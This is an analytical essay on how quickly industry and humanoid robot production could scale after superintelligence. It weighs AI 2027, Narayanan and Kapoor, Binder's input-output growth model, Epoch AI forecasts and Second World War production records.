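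Private buyers might be slow to automate. According to the Irish Times' *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* (2026), robotic grocery warehouses seem to make more business sense in densely populated countries such as Britain. A superintelligence could make these warehouses cheaper, but a supermarket with a working warehouse would still have to decide whether replacing it was worthwhile.

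### The outside world as a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives the most developed explanation of why change might be slow. It distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption. A breakthrough in methods can be sudden, but the later steps depend on experience, because developers put a product into use, see where it fails and improve it before using it more widely.

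Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that learned through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades. Each round of driving could be only somewhat larger than the last because mistakes could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries, and sometimes individual organisations, to need their own loops.

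Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electric power brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

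The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds that self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently from data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, and the paper argues that future AI could learn at least as efficiently as people. It also argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Doctors, for instance, started asking chatbots for advice without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system.

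The point about learning is strong, because a superintelligence would, almost by definition, not need decades of trial and error to master a factory. The comparison with doctors is less useful here, since anyone can open a chatbot for free, while a robot factory needs land, machinery and many suppliers. Kokotajlo's group admits that robots and refitted factories face more barriers than software does, but thinks the barriers can be overcome, especially with an AI helping with the engineering and the bureaucracy.

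Electrification also only partly supports a forecast of decades. Much of the delay came from working out how to reorganise old factories, whereas builders of a new zone could start with a layout designed for robots. They would still need some experiments, because nobody has run an economy of that kind before.

Two further points limit how far Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against a fast buildout. They leave military AI out of their analysis, whereas the zones in AI 2027 exist to speed up a military buildup. They also doubt the premise that AI able to do virtually everything people can do will emerge from a laboratory. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written in 2025 with members of the AI 2027 team, they say it won't, because building it will require slow feedback from the real world. They agree that if someone nevertheless developed and deployed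 such a system within a decade, the result would not be normal at all and their framework would have failed.

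## The view that it takes years, not months or decades

In his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates how quickly industry could expand without human labour. His results fall between the fast and the sceptical forecasts. A fully automated American economy could eventually double its physical output about once a year. But the first doubling of electricity output, which Binder uses as a rough measure of the economy's size, would probably take four to five years, because the United States makes too little of the machinery and metal needed for new factories.

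Binder assumes that AI and robots can do the work people do at a competitive cost, but he does not assume superintelligence. In his main calculations, every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, with machines in place of workers. He therefore calls his growth rates a conservative lower bound for anyone who also expects AI to improve technology quickly.

### How a table of purchases gives a growth rate

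An input-output table is an official record of what each industry buys from every other industry. One entry might show how much electricity aluminium smelters buy, and another how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's essay in AI Frontiers.

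Other official tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Together, the tables make it possible to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method.

A made-up economy with two industries, metal and machines, shows how the calculation works.

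| | Metal industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Metal used up per $1 of output | none | $0.50 |
| Machines needed per $1 of yearly output | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines worn out per $1 of output | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Suppose this economy owns $200 million of machines and puts half of them in each industry. The metal plants make $50 million of metal a year, which is exactly what the machine plants need to make $100 million of machines. Of those, $20 million replace worn-out machines and the other $80 million add to the stock, which therefore grows at 80/200, or 0.4 a year. No other split could sustain faster growth, because putting more machines in the metal plants would leave some metal unused, and putting fewer there would leave the machine plants short of metal.

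New machines start producing straight away, so growth compounds continuously. After t years the stock has multiplied by e^(0.4t), so it doubles every (ln 2)/0.4, or about 1.7, years.

Binder solves the same problem for hundreds of industries using matrices. The equation is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of each industry. Per unit of output, A lists the inputs that industries buy and use up, D the capital they need to replace what wears out, and B the total capital they need. The growth rate g is the maximum rate at which the industries can grow in balance, and only one mix of industries can achieve it.

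### A doubling time of about a year

Binder uses American tables that cover 398 industries and adds two industries to replace human labour. One makes robot bodies, at $30,000 each. A robot that works around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. The other runs data centres. He estimates that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment, could replace over a hundred workers.

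His calculation also covers mines, power stations, roads and water systems, which Davidson and Hadshar's estimate from manufacturing accounts left out.

The table shows how Binder's growth rate falls as he adds more costs. Normal use means plants run for as many hours as they do now. Near-continuous running means they operate day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Each doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.

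| Costs included, cumulatively | Normal use | Near-continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 a year (14 months) | 0.85 a year (10 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
| Building and delivery delays | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |

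The cost of robots and computing has little effect on the doubling time because they account for only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with near-continuous running would rise from 11 to 18 months. The expense of humanoids is therefore a reason to reject Binder's conclusion only if they stay extremely expensive.

Consumption has a far larger effect. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving in which people consume roughly half of what the economy could reinvest. Binder thinks competition might push investment higher. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the other after two years.

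These results don't depend much on using American data. Binder finds similar rates for other rich countries. He couldn't find reliable tables for China, but he expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its production uses more labour and less capital.

### What building delays do to growth

A factory under construction uses up steel and machinery without producing anything. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years could have more than doubled output in the meantime. But builders install some of the materials only near the end, so Binder counts the average delay as half the construction time. If buildings took two years, for an average delay of one year, and equipment arrived immediately, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.60, and the doubling time would rise from 11 to 14 months.

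Delays matter more as the underlying growth rate rises. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a single industry to explain why. Suppose its capital would grow at rate a if new machines started work at once, but each machine takes T years to come into use. Growth today then depends on how much capital existed T years ago. If capital actually grows at rate g, that was e^(−gT) times today's amount, so g = a × e^(−gT).

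With a = 0.79 and a two-year delay, g is 0.37. If a superintelligence redesigned the machines so that a doubled to 1.58, g would rise only to 0.54, whereas without the delay g would double. A superintelligence that made factories much more productive but couldn't build them any faster would therefore get only part of the benefit.

### Why the first doubling is slower

All these rates are for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and the American economy is far from that mix. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

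Adding a clothing industry to the two-industry example shows why this matters. The clothing industry owns $600 million of machines and uses no metal. The machine plants still make $100 million of machines a year, but now $80 million of those must replace worn-out machines across the economy. That leaves $20 million for expansion, so the total stock of machines initially grows by only 2.5% a year.

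If clothing output stays constant and every additional machine goes to the metal and machine plants, the total stock takes about seven years to double. The next doubling takes 2.6 years and the one after that 2.1. The doubling time keeps falling towards the original economy's 1.7 years as clothing becomes a smaller part of the total.

Binder also has a simple formula for the first doubling. Suppose investors put a fixed share s of the existing economy's output, Y, into a new automated sector. The sector starts with no capital and reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows according to

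dK/dt = gK + sY.

The solution is K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K = kY. Here k is the capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Substituting kY for K and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s).

About 13% of American output currently goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on s. With s = 0.13, k = 3 and g = 0.56, gk/s is 12.9. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 2.63, and dividing that by g gives 4.7 years.

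The amount invested matters relatively little. If investors put in only 0.1% of output instead of 13%, the first doubling would take about 13 years, which is less than three times as long. Most of the growth comes from the automated sector's own reinvestment, so a faster growth rate helps much more than a larger initial investment. But for total output to double within one year with 13% invested, g would have to be about 4.7, which means the automated sector would have to double every eight weeks.

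### Electricity, machinery and robots

In a more detailed simulation, Binder starts 71 industries at their actual sizes and limits each one's output to what its installed plant can produce. An imaginary planner directs investment to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries quickly, while household consumption stays at today's level.

Machinery and metals double within months because they start small and the planner can direct a lot of investment to them. Construction takes longer. Utilities, which include electricity, are the slowest of the important industries because electricity is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. If there are no building delays, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years at normal use and in 2.4 years with near-continuous running. A second doubling then takes 1.9 and 1.4 years respectively.

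In the faster case, building delays of half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to roughly four. If half of output is available for investment and all new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder's most plausible combinations of delay and saving give four to five years for the first doubling. With a one-year delay and only 30% of output invested, it takes 6.7 years.

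Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed things up, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb the extra investment. A government determined to build robots at any cost would face the same limit.

The number of robots grows much faster than electricity output. In the simulation with near-continuous running and no building delays, it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. These are total numbers of robots, whereas AI 2027 gives a rate of a million new robots a month. At the model's long-run growth rate of about 0.7 a year, a stock of 20 million would gain about 14 million robots a year. That is close to AI 2027's rate, but it comes about four years after full automation instead of one year after superintelligence.

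But building a million robots a month doesn't require the whole economy to double first. Binder assumes that a robot uses about one kilowatt, so 20 million robots would draw 20 gigawatts, a few percent of what American power stations generate on average. So the slow first doubling of electricity is stronger evidence against a rapid transformation of the whole economy than against a narrower effort to build robots.

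### Reusing what already exists

AI 2027 expects its zones to gain a lot at first from cannibalising existing equipment. Binder tests a similar idea by letting his planner scrap existing buildings and machines and reuse their components. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, but this option brings the first doubling of electricity forward by a few months at most, even if the planner can recover an unrealistically high share of their value.

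Most of those assets are houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which are little use for making machinery. Much of the rest produces things people still need. Binder also models households putting off buying cars and other durable goods, and finds a negligible effect.

Converting car plants would do little for the quantity Binder measures here, because car plants don't generate electricity. But a robot maker might use their buildings, presses and assembly lines directly, so it's still an open question whether converting them would produce robots quickly.

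### Older and cheaper ways of making things

Binder thinks his assumption of unchanged production methods is too cautious. Firms without human workers would not need offices, payroll departments or drivers' cabs. They could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when output doubles every year.

Superintelligent AIs might return to older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate the economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with expensive equipment. He then lets each of 97 industries choose the cheapest method from five sets of tables dating from 1947 to 2017.

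With all these changes, his central estimate for the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about the savings from removing offices and other things that only human workers need. With the fastest building times he considers realistic, those savings alone give a doubling time of about nine months.

If the other numbers stay the same, the formula for the first doubling gives 3.2 years at a growth rate of 1 and 1.9 years at a growth rate of 2. The wait would be somewhat shorter if the new methods also needed less capital per unit of output. But firms would first have to build these new kinds of plant, and there are no longer as many old steel mills as Binder's calculation would require.

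### Epoch AI's forecast for humanoids

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière examine what it would take to make the robots themselves. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, and ask how many humanoids a year the world could be making by the end of 2030.

Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Past surges in demand, including wartime ones, suggested a higher range of 10 to 30 million. They lowered it because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and because the supply of precision gears would take time to catch up.

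Starting from 200,000 humanoids a year, output would have to double every nine to twelve months to reach 1.5 to 3 million a year within three years, and every six to eight months to reach 5 to 10 million. AI 2027's scenario has output reaching twelve million a year, just above the plausible range, but in one year rather than three.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take only about 20 assembly plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take 40,000 construction workers, and between 40,000 and 120,000 people would then work in them.

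Binder uses Epoch AI's forecast as a check on his own and considers the two broadly comparable. The agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts describe different scenarios. In Epoch AI's forecast, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Binder assumes that machines can do all the work from the start. Epoch AI's expansion could be faster if AI directed it, and Binder's could be slower if companies first had to make enough robots to automate their plants. The two expansions might also happen partly in sequence, with a few years of human-led growth before Binder's fully automated economy could get going.

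### What the method might miss

Input-output tables combine many products into one industry, which can hide a shortage of a particular product. The 71-industry model treats all machinery as one industry, so spare capacity for making tractors counts the same as capacity for making precision gears. It represents the robot industry as a mix of existing industries (40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment). The model therefore can't show whether manufacturers would run out of a particular part for a robot's joints.

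A reader suggested to Binder, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, that advanced chips might hold back growth. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can compensate for long lead times by investing more in the chip industry. But he acknowledged that a shortage could be "hidden within a larger sector", and said he hadn't investigated this in detail. A small share of total cost isn't much reassurance during the first few years, because a shortage of even a cheap part can limit growth.

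In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also leaves out order backlogs, such as the multi-year queues for turbines and transformers, because they reflect how many customers are waiting rather than how long a turbine takes to make. That is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but a company that needs a turbine next year would still have to wait in the queue. For his fastest building times, he assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay.

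The imaginary planner is another generous assumption, since it knows years ahead exactly how much every industry will need. Binder defends it with a mathematical result called the turnpike theorem. According to the theorem, whatever a planner wants to produce, the best long-term plan is to build the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the final product near the end. Disagreement about goals therefore wouldn't change the early investments much, but mistakes could. The theorem also doesn't show that competing companies would find the plan.

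Some omissions make the estimate too slow. The simulation holds net exports at their current level, so the United States can't import more machine tools from countries that make more of them. Binder also points out that AI investment will probably have shifted the economy towards capital goods before full automation arrives. Other omissions could make the estimate too fast, because investors might take time to redirect their money and the first automated building projects would probably be slower than later ones. He doesn't try to estimate the net effect.

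### Whether a possible path is a likely one

A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair description of the calculations, which assume full automation and then work out what the economy could do with it.

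Binder gives separate reasons for expecting people to take the opportunity. In AI Frontiers, he argues that a country or state that banned the robots would only drive the factories elsewhere. He also thinks people could do the few tasks that AI couldn't until output had grown many times over. These arguments make it hard to see how growth could stay slow indefinitely, but they are weaker evidence that it would start promptly.

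Many economists expect much less growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth implicitly assume that full automation won't happen. That doesn't quite describe Moll and Imas's view, since they think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun but expect "long and variable lags" before it affects growth.

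The two sides also measure different things. Moll and Imas forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If the number of robots sold doubled and their price halved, spending on robots wouldn't change. Physical output could therefore grow much faster than GDP, but the difference in measurement can hardly explain the whole gap between 5% and a doubling every year or two.

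Binder accepts that businesses will take time to adopt the new technology. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error because nobody knows whether AI able to replace human workers will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That makes sense for forecasting the date of an industrial explosion, but not for estimating how long the buildout takes once the AI exists. A three-year delay would be most of the difference between AI 2027's estimate of one year and Binder's estimate of four or five.

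## Is wartime mobilisation a fair precedent?

The American war economy is the main historical evidence that industry can switch to new products quickly, and AI 2027 uses it as the baseline for its fivefold speed-up. American factories expanded their output enormously, but they started well before the country entered the war, and car companies did much of their war work in new buildings.

### Aircraft and tank output, year by year

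The aircraft figures from 1940 onwards come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a compilation of official Army Air Forces statistics. The 1939 figure is approximate. The tank figures come from *U.S. arms production*, and those for 1942 and 1943 match the rounded totals that Crawford and Cook compiled for the Army in *Procurement* (1952).

| Year | Military aircraft | Multiple of previous year | Tanks | Multiple of previous year |
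|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,000 | | none listed | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | about 3 | 331 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 4,052 | 12.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 24,997 | 6.2 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 29,497 | 1.2 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 17,565 | 0.6 |

Counting aircraft understates the growth, because the average plane became much larger. Production of heavy bombers rose from 61 in 1940 to 15,173 in 1944. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, aircraft output measured by weight rose 45-fold over those four years, which means it doubled about every nine months.

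The slowdown at the end was partly due to limited demand. Another chapter, *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, concludes that the country could have made more munitions in 1944 than it did, but the armed forces didn't need more. The 1944 figures therefore understate what was physically possible.

### The head start before Pearl Harbor

The expansion of American aircraft production began with foreign money. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and about 6,000 more in April and May 1940. By that autumn, Britain's planned purchases exceeded 14,000. These orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the United States enlarged its own programme. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* credits them with bringing forward the wartime peak by as much as a year.

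In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who took charge of production for the government, warned that building them would take two and a half years. He was slightly too pessimistic. Total deliveries from July 1940 onwards passed 50,000 in August 1942, about 27 months after Roosevelt's speech. That was also the first month in which factories delivered planes at a rate of more than 50,000 a year.

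The short-term targets were much too high. In July 1940, American and British officials planned for 12,899 military aircraft in the nine months to April 1941, but factories delivered only 6,933, according to *Production Planning and Organization*.

Some of the early delay came from a dispute over profits and taxes, not from engineering. In June 1940 Congress lowered the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of 16 to 20. Seven weeks after Congress had provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. In October Congress gave the manufacturers most of what they wanted. This supports Kokotajlo's argument that the speed of past mobilisations already reflects a good deal of political delay.

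When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat-plane factories that the government had authorised after June 1940 had produced an aircraft, and none reached full production before 1943. Older plants, which their owners had enlarged during the previous two years, produced most of the combat planes in 1942.

The measured growth therefore depends heavily on the starting date. Monthly aircraft output rose 36-fold from January 1940 to its peak in March 1944, but only 3.7-fold if measured from December 1941. Humanoid makers are already expanding, so a robot buildout would have some head start too. But in AI 2027 the physical world has hardly changed when superintelligence arrives, which is a worse starting position than American industry had at Pearl Harbor.

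### What the car companies did

Car companies were having their best years since 1929 and didn't want to stop making cars. In 1941 the government told them to cut production, first by 20% and then by 43% for the year starting in August, mainly to save steel and other materials. It halted all production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942.

The industry had claimed that it could convert only 10–15% of its machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. Union leaders and machine-tool makers thought the figure was 50%. By June 1942, about 66% of the industry's machine tools were doing war work, and the companies had finished most of the conversion. This supports the fast view, because the people who knew the plants best had badly underestimated how much they could convert, or at least how much they were willing to.

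Full output took much longer. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives these average times for aircraft plants:

| Project | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months |
| Switching a working plant to another type of plane | 28 months |
| New engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Enlarging a plant already in production | 21 months |

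Converting an engine factory was no faster than building one, because making the special machinery took about as long as constructing the new building. Switching between types of plane reduced output by less than the 28 months imply, since a plant usually kept making the old type while it prepared for the new one.

Much of the car companies' war work also took place in new factories. Buick, Chevrolet, Studebaker and Ford built new plants for aircraft engines. Car companies made well over half of the country's aircraft engines and many aircraft parts, but only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled complete aircraft on a large scale. The industry's managers, engineers and production methods may have mattered as much as its old buildings.

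Chrysler's tank factory near Detroit was also new, and much quicker than the average aircraft plant. In mid-1940 the government asked Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, whether his company could make tanks. He said yes and asked where he could see one, according to Michiganology's *arsenal of democracy*. The factory delivered its first tank on 24 April 1941, less than a year later.

### The shortage of machine tools

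During the aircraft expansion, the Army Air Forces spent about 61% of its plant money on machinery and 35% on buildings. In 1941, a shortage of machine tools and materials held up munitions production. The car companies made the shortage worse by insisting on new tools while smaller firms had idle machines.

The machine tool shortage didn't last. Officials noticed a surplus in 1942, and by the middle of 1943 it was substantial. Crawford and Cook blame other shortages, of workers, materials and plants, for the slower growth of Army procurement in 1943. New factories also needed time to reach full production. In December 1942, the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less.

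This history partly supports both sides. A determined government overcame a severe shortage of production machinery within a couple of years. But that is longer than the whole buildout in AI 2027, and the factories didn't reach full output as soon as the shortage ended.

### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way cars were built. The original plan was for Ford to make 100 kits of parts a month for the B-24, a four-engined bomber that other companies would assemble. In spring 1941, officials raised the target to 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month.

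Workers began clearing trees from the Willow Run site on 28 March 1941, according to History.com's *This Day In History*. Parts of the plant were operating by September, and Ford formally opened it on 22 October, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford delivered its first complete bombers in September 1942, about 18 months after clearing began. It delivered 24 that year, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Monthly output peaked at 428 in August 1944, 41 months after clearing began.

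Design changes caused much of the delay. The Army released eight sets of changes to the B-24 between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, and later changes sometimes stopped production. Ford had chosen steel dies, which suit long runs of identical parts but make changes difficult. The company also struggled to attract workers because the plant was far from Detroit and had little housing nearby, according to the Encyclopedia of Detroit. In September 1943, Army officials seriously suggested that the government take over management of the plant.

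A year later Willow Run was a success. In 1944 it produced more airframes by weight than any other plant in the country, and its output in its best month was half that of the entire German airframe industry in its best month.

Ford's mistakes explain only part of the delay. The average new assembly plant took 18 months to produce its first acceptable aircraft, so Willow Run fell behind only during the ramp-up that followed. Consolidated, which had designed the B-24, ran a plant at Fort Worth that the government had ordered at about the same time as Willow Run. The Fort Worth plant delivered 50 planes in 1942 and 1,233 in 1943, nearly the same as Willow Run, although it depended partly on kits from Ford. North American's plant in Kansas City delivered 435 and 1,701 in the same years, but it made a smaller bomber with two engines.

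A superintelligence could probably have avoided the unsuitable dies, and a special economic zone could have built housing early. The design changes are a harder problem, because if a superintelligence keeps improving its robots, each hardware change may disrupt the factories that make them. The Army Air Forces handled design changes by sending finished planes to separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Robot makers could deliver some improvements as software, but a new gear or motor would still require changes on the production line.

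### How much a sudden demand speeds up growth

Denain and Rivière compare how quickly production grew before and after six sudden increases in demand. Their figures are annual multipliers, so 1.25 means production grew 25% a year. The last two columns of the table are derived from their figures.

| Case | Before | After | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
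| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks accelerated growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Each figure is the annual growth multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it. Soviet tank production, for example, went from growing 32% a year to 91% a year. The ratio is only 1.4 (1.91 divided by 1.32), even though percentage growth almost tripled and the doubling time fell by more than half.

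The range fits four of the six rows. Synthetic rubber is far above it, perhaps because the industry started from almost nothing. Building that industry still took four years with massive government funding.

The row for FPV drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, shows growth of 32% a year. That is below the range, although Denain and Rivière's summary mentions Ukraine-war drones as an example of growth within it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their account of FPV production, which grew from small workshops to more than two million drones a year. It is close to their trend for drones of all kinds, so the row may describe the wider market.

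The fighter figure may be slightly high. In the Army Air Forces' statistics, the largest annual increase in fighter output from 1940 to 1944 was 2.6-fold, in 1941.

Denain and Rivière apply the range to humanoids by assuming that output would otherwise double every nine months, or grow 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. There is no strong reason to think that a shock multiplies existing growth, since an industry that is already expanding quickly may have less room to speed up. American tanks are the only case in the table that tests this, with a ratio of 1.7.

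### Tenfold growth, for how long?

Kokotajlo's guess of a billion robots a year extrapolates from a tenfold rise in combat aircraft output over the first year or two of the war effort. The official figures are close to that if the rise took two years rather than one. Output of combat aircraft, including reconnaissance planes, rose eightfold from about 3,000 in 1940 to 24,900 in 1942, then grew 2.2-fold in 1943 and 1.4-fold in 1944. Among the fastest-growing products, tank output rose 75-fold in two years from a very small base, and heavy bomber output rose 43-fold. Neither came near another tenfold increase in the third year.

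His guess requires a 100,000-fold increase, but military aircraft production grew about 48-fold between 1939 and 1944. The wartime record therefore does not support a billion robots a year, even with a fivefold speed-up.

AI 2027's figure of a million robots a month is much closer to the wartime record. Suppose humanoid output started at 200,000 a year, as in Denain and Rivière's illustrative case, and grew 45-fold, as aircraft output did by weight between 1940 and 1944. It would reach nine million a year, or 750,000 a month. At five times the wartime speed, this growth would take about ten months.

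The projected increase is smaller if the comparison starts at Pearl Harbor. A 3.7-fold increase in 27 months, sped up five times, would be about 18-fold over a year, taking production from 200,000 robots a year to roughly 300,000 a month. Without the speed-up, neither version of the comparison comes anywhere near the scenario's figure within a year. Most of the projected growth therefore depends on the fivefold speed-up, for which the war provides no direct evidence.

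### Advantages the war economy had

In the Second World War, governments could compel industry to change. The US government stopped car production and paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that this kind of intervention matters a great deal. American and European shell production grew more slowly after the invasion of Ukraine than American fighter production did in the 1940s, even though an artillery shell is far simpler than a fighter plane. The zones in AI 2027 have government backing, which makes them closer to the 1940s case.

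The Depression had also left unused capacity. In December 1940, Walter Reuther of the car workers' union argued that half of the car industry's capacity was idle and could make 500 fighters a day. But the Department of Commerce's *Survey of Current Business* (1941) reported that many makers of durable goods were already running close to capacity by the end of 1940. Idle plants and workers may have made the first year or so easier, but most of the later growth required new factories.

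Wartime mobilisation also had the advantage of existing designs. Every aircraft the Army Air Forces fought with was in production or under development before Pearl Harbor, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, and aircraft rarely went from conception to combat in less than three years. A robot buildout could likewise start with existing humanoids. If those proved too clumsy or fragile, as Lee expects, the buildout would first need new designs and time to test them.

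Robots are more complex than wartime products in some respects, since they need computer chips, which tanks lacked, and dozens of small precision gears. But aircraft were hard to make by the standards of the day. In an extract in *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024), Brian Potter writes that a plane cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car. Manufacturers had been building planes largely by hand and had to invent mass-production methods as they went. Humanoid makers can borrow many of their methods from today's car and electronics industries, so it isn't clear whether robot production would be harder or easier to scale up than wartime production was.

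### Advantages a robot buildout might have

Robot makers could expect much larger profits than the aircraft companies of 1940, which spent that summer arguing about an 8% profit limit and worrying that peace would leave them with useless factories. A company selling robots that cost far less than human workers would have less reason to hesitate before building a factory, although it might still worry that a better design would soon make the factory obsolete.

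Better management could be a bigger advantage. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study that found that the time needed to expand their management was one of the main limits on how fast they could grow. An AI that can run many copies of itself would largely remove that limit.

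Superintelligent AI might also shorten the time factories take to learn. The weight of airframes produced per worker rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labour needed for one B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours to 18,600 during 1943 alone. Some of these gains came from better tools and larger production runs, which planning can't replace, but some came from lessons that an AI could have passed on to every plant at once.

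Finally, robots can join the workforce that makes more robots, which wartime aircraft could not do. The aircraft industry grew from under 100,000 workers to 2.1 million during the war, while competing for them with the armed forces and other war industries. But the benefit of robot labour would probably be small at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that the assembly plants would need relatively few people, so a shortage of assembly workers is unlikely to limit production in the first year. Robots would help more in the mines, parts factories and construction sites that supply those plants, once enough capable robots were available.

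## Can car and electronics plants be turned over to robots?

Benjamin Todd bases his figure of a billion robots a year on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that car plants would produce only half as much weight when making robots, which gives about 840 million a year. He calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing to tell him how feasible it is.

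He expects the expansion to take far longer without the car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years if output doubled annually, compared with perhaps under five years if car plants were converted. He guesses that superintelligence could speed this up by two to ten times. A twofold speed-up would cut conversion to two and a half years, but a robot industry that had to build its own factories would still need more than eight.

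### Weight, floor space and parts

People would still want cars, but keeping half of the plants on cars would only halve the number of robots. Some plants also have spare capacity. Tesla's line for the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, could make 100,000 cars a year, but recent sales were only about 30,000, according to Digital Today (2026).

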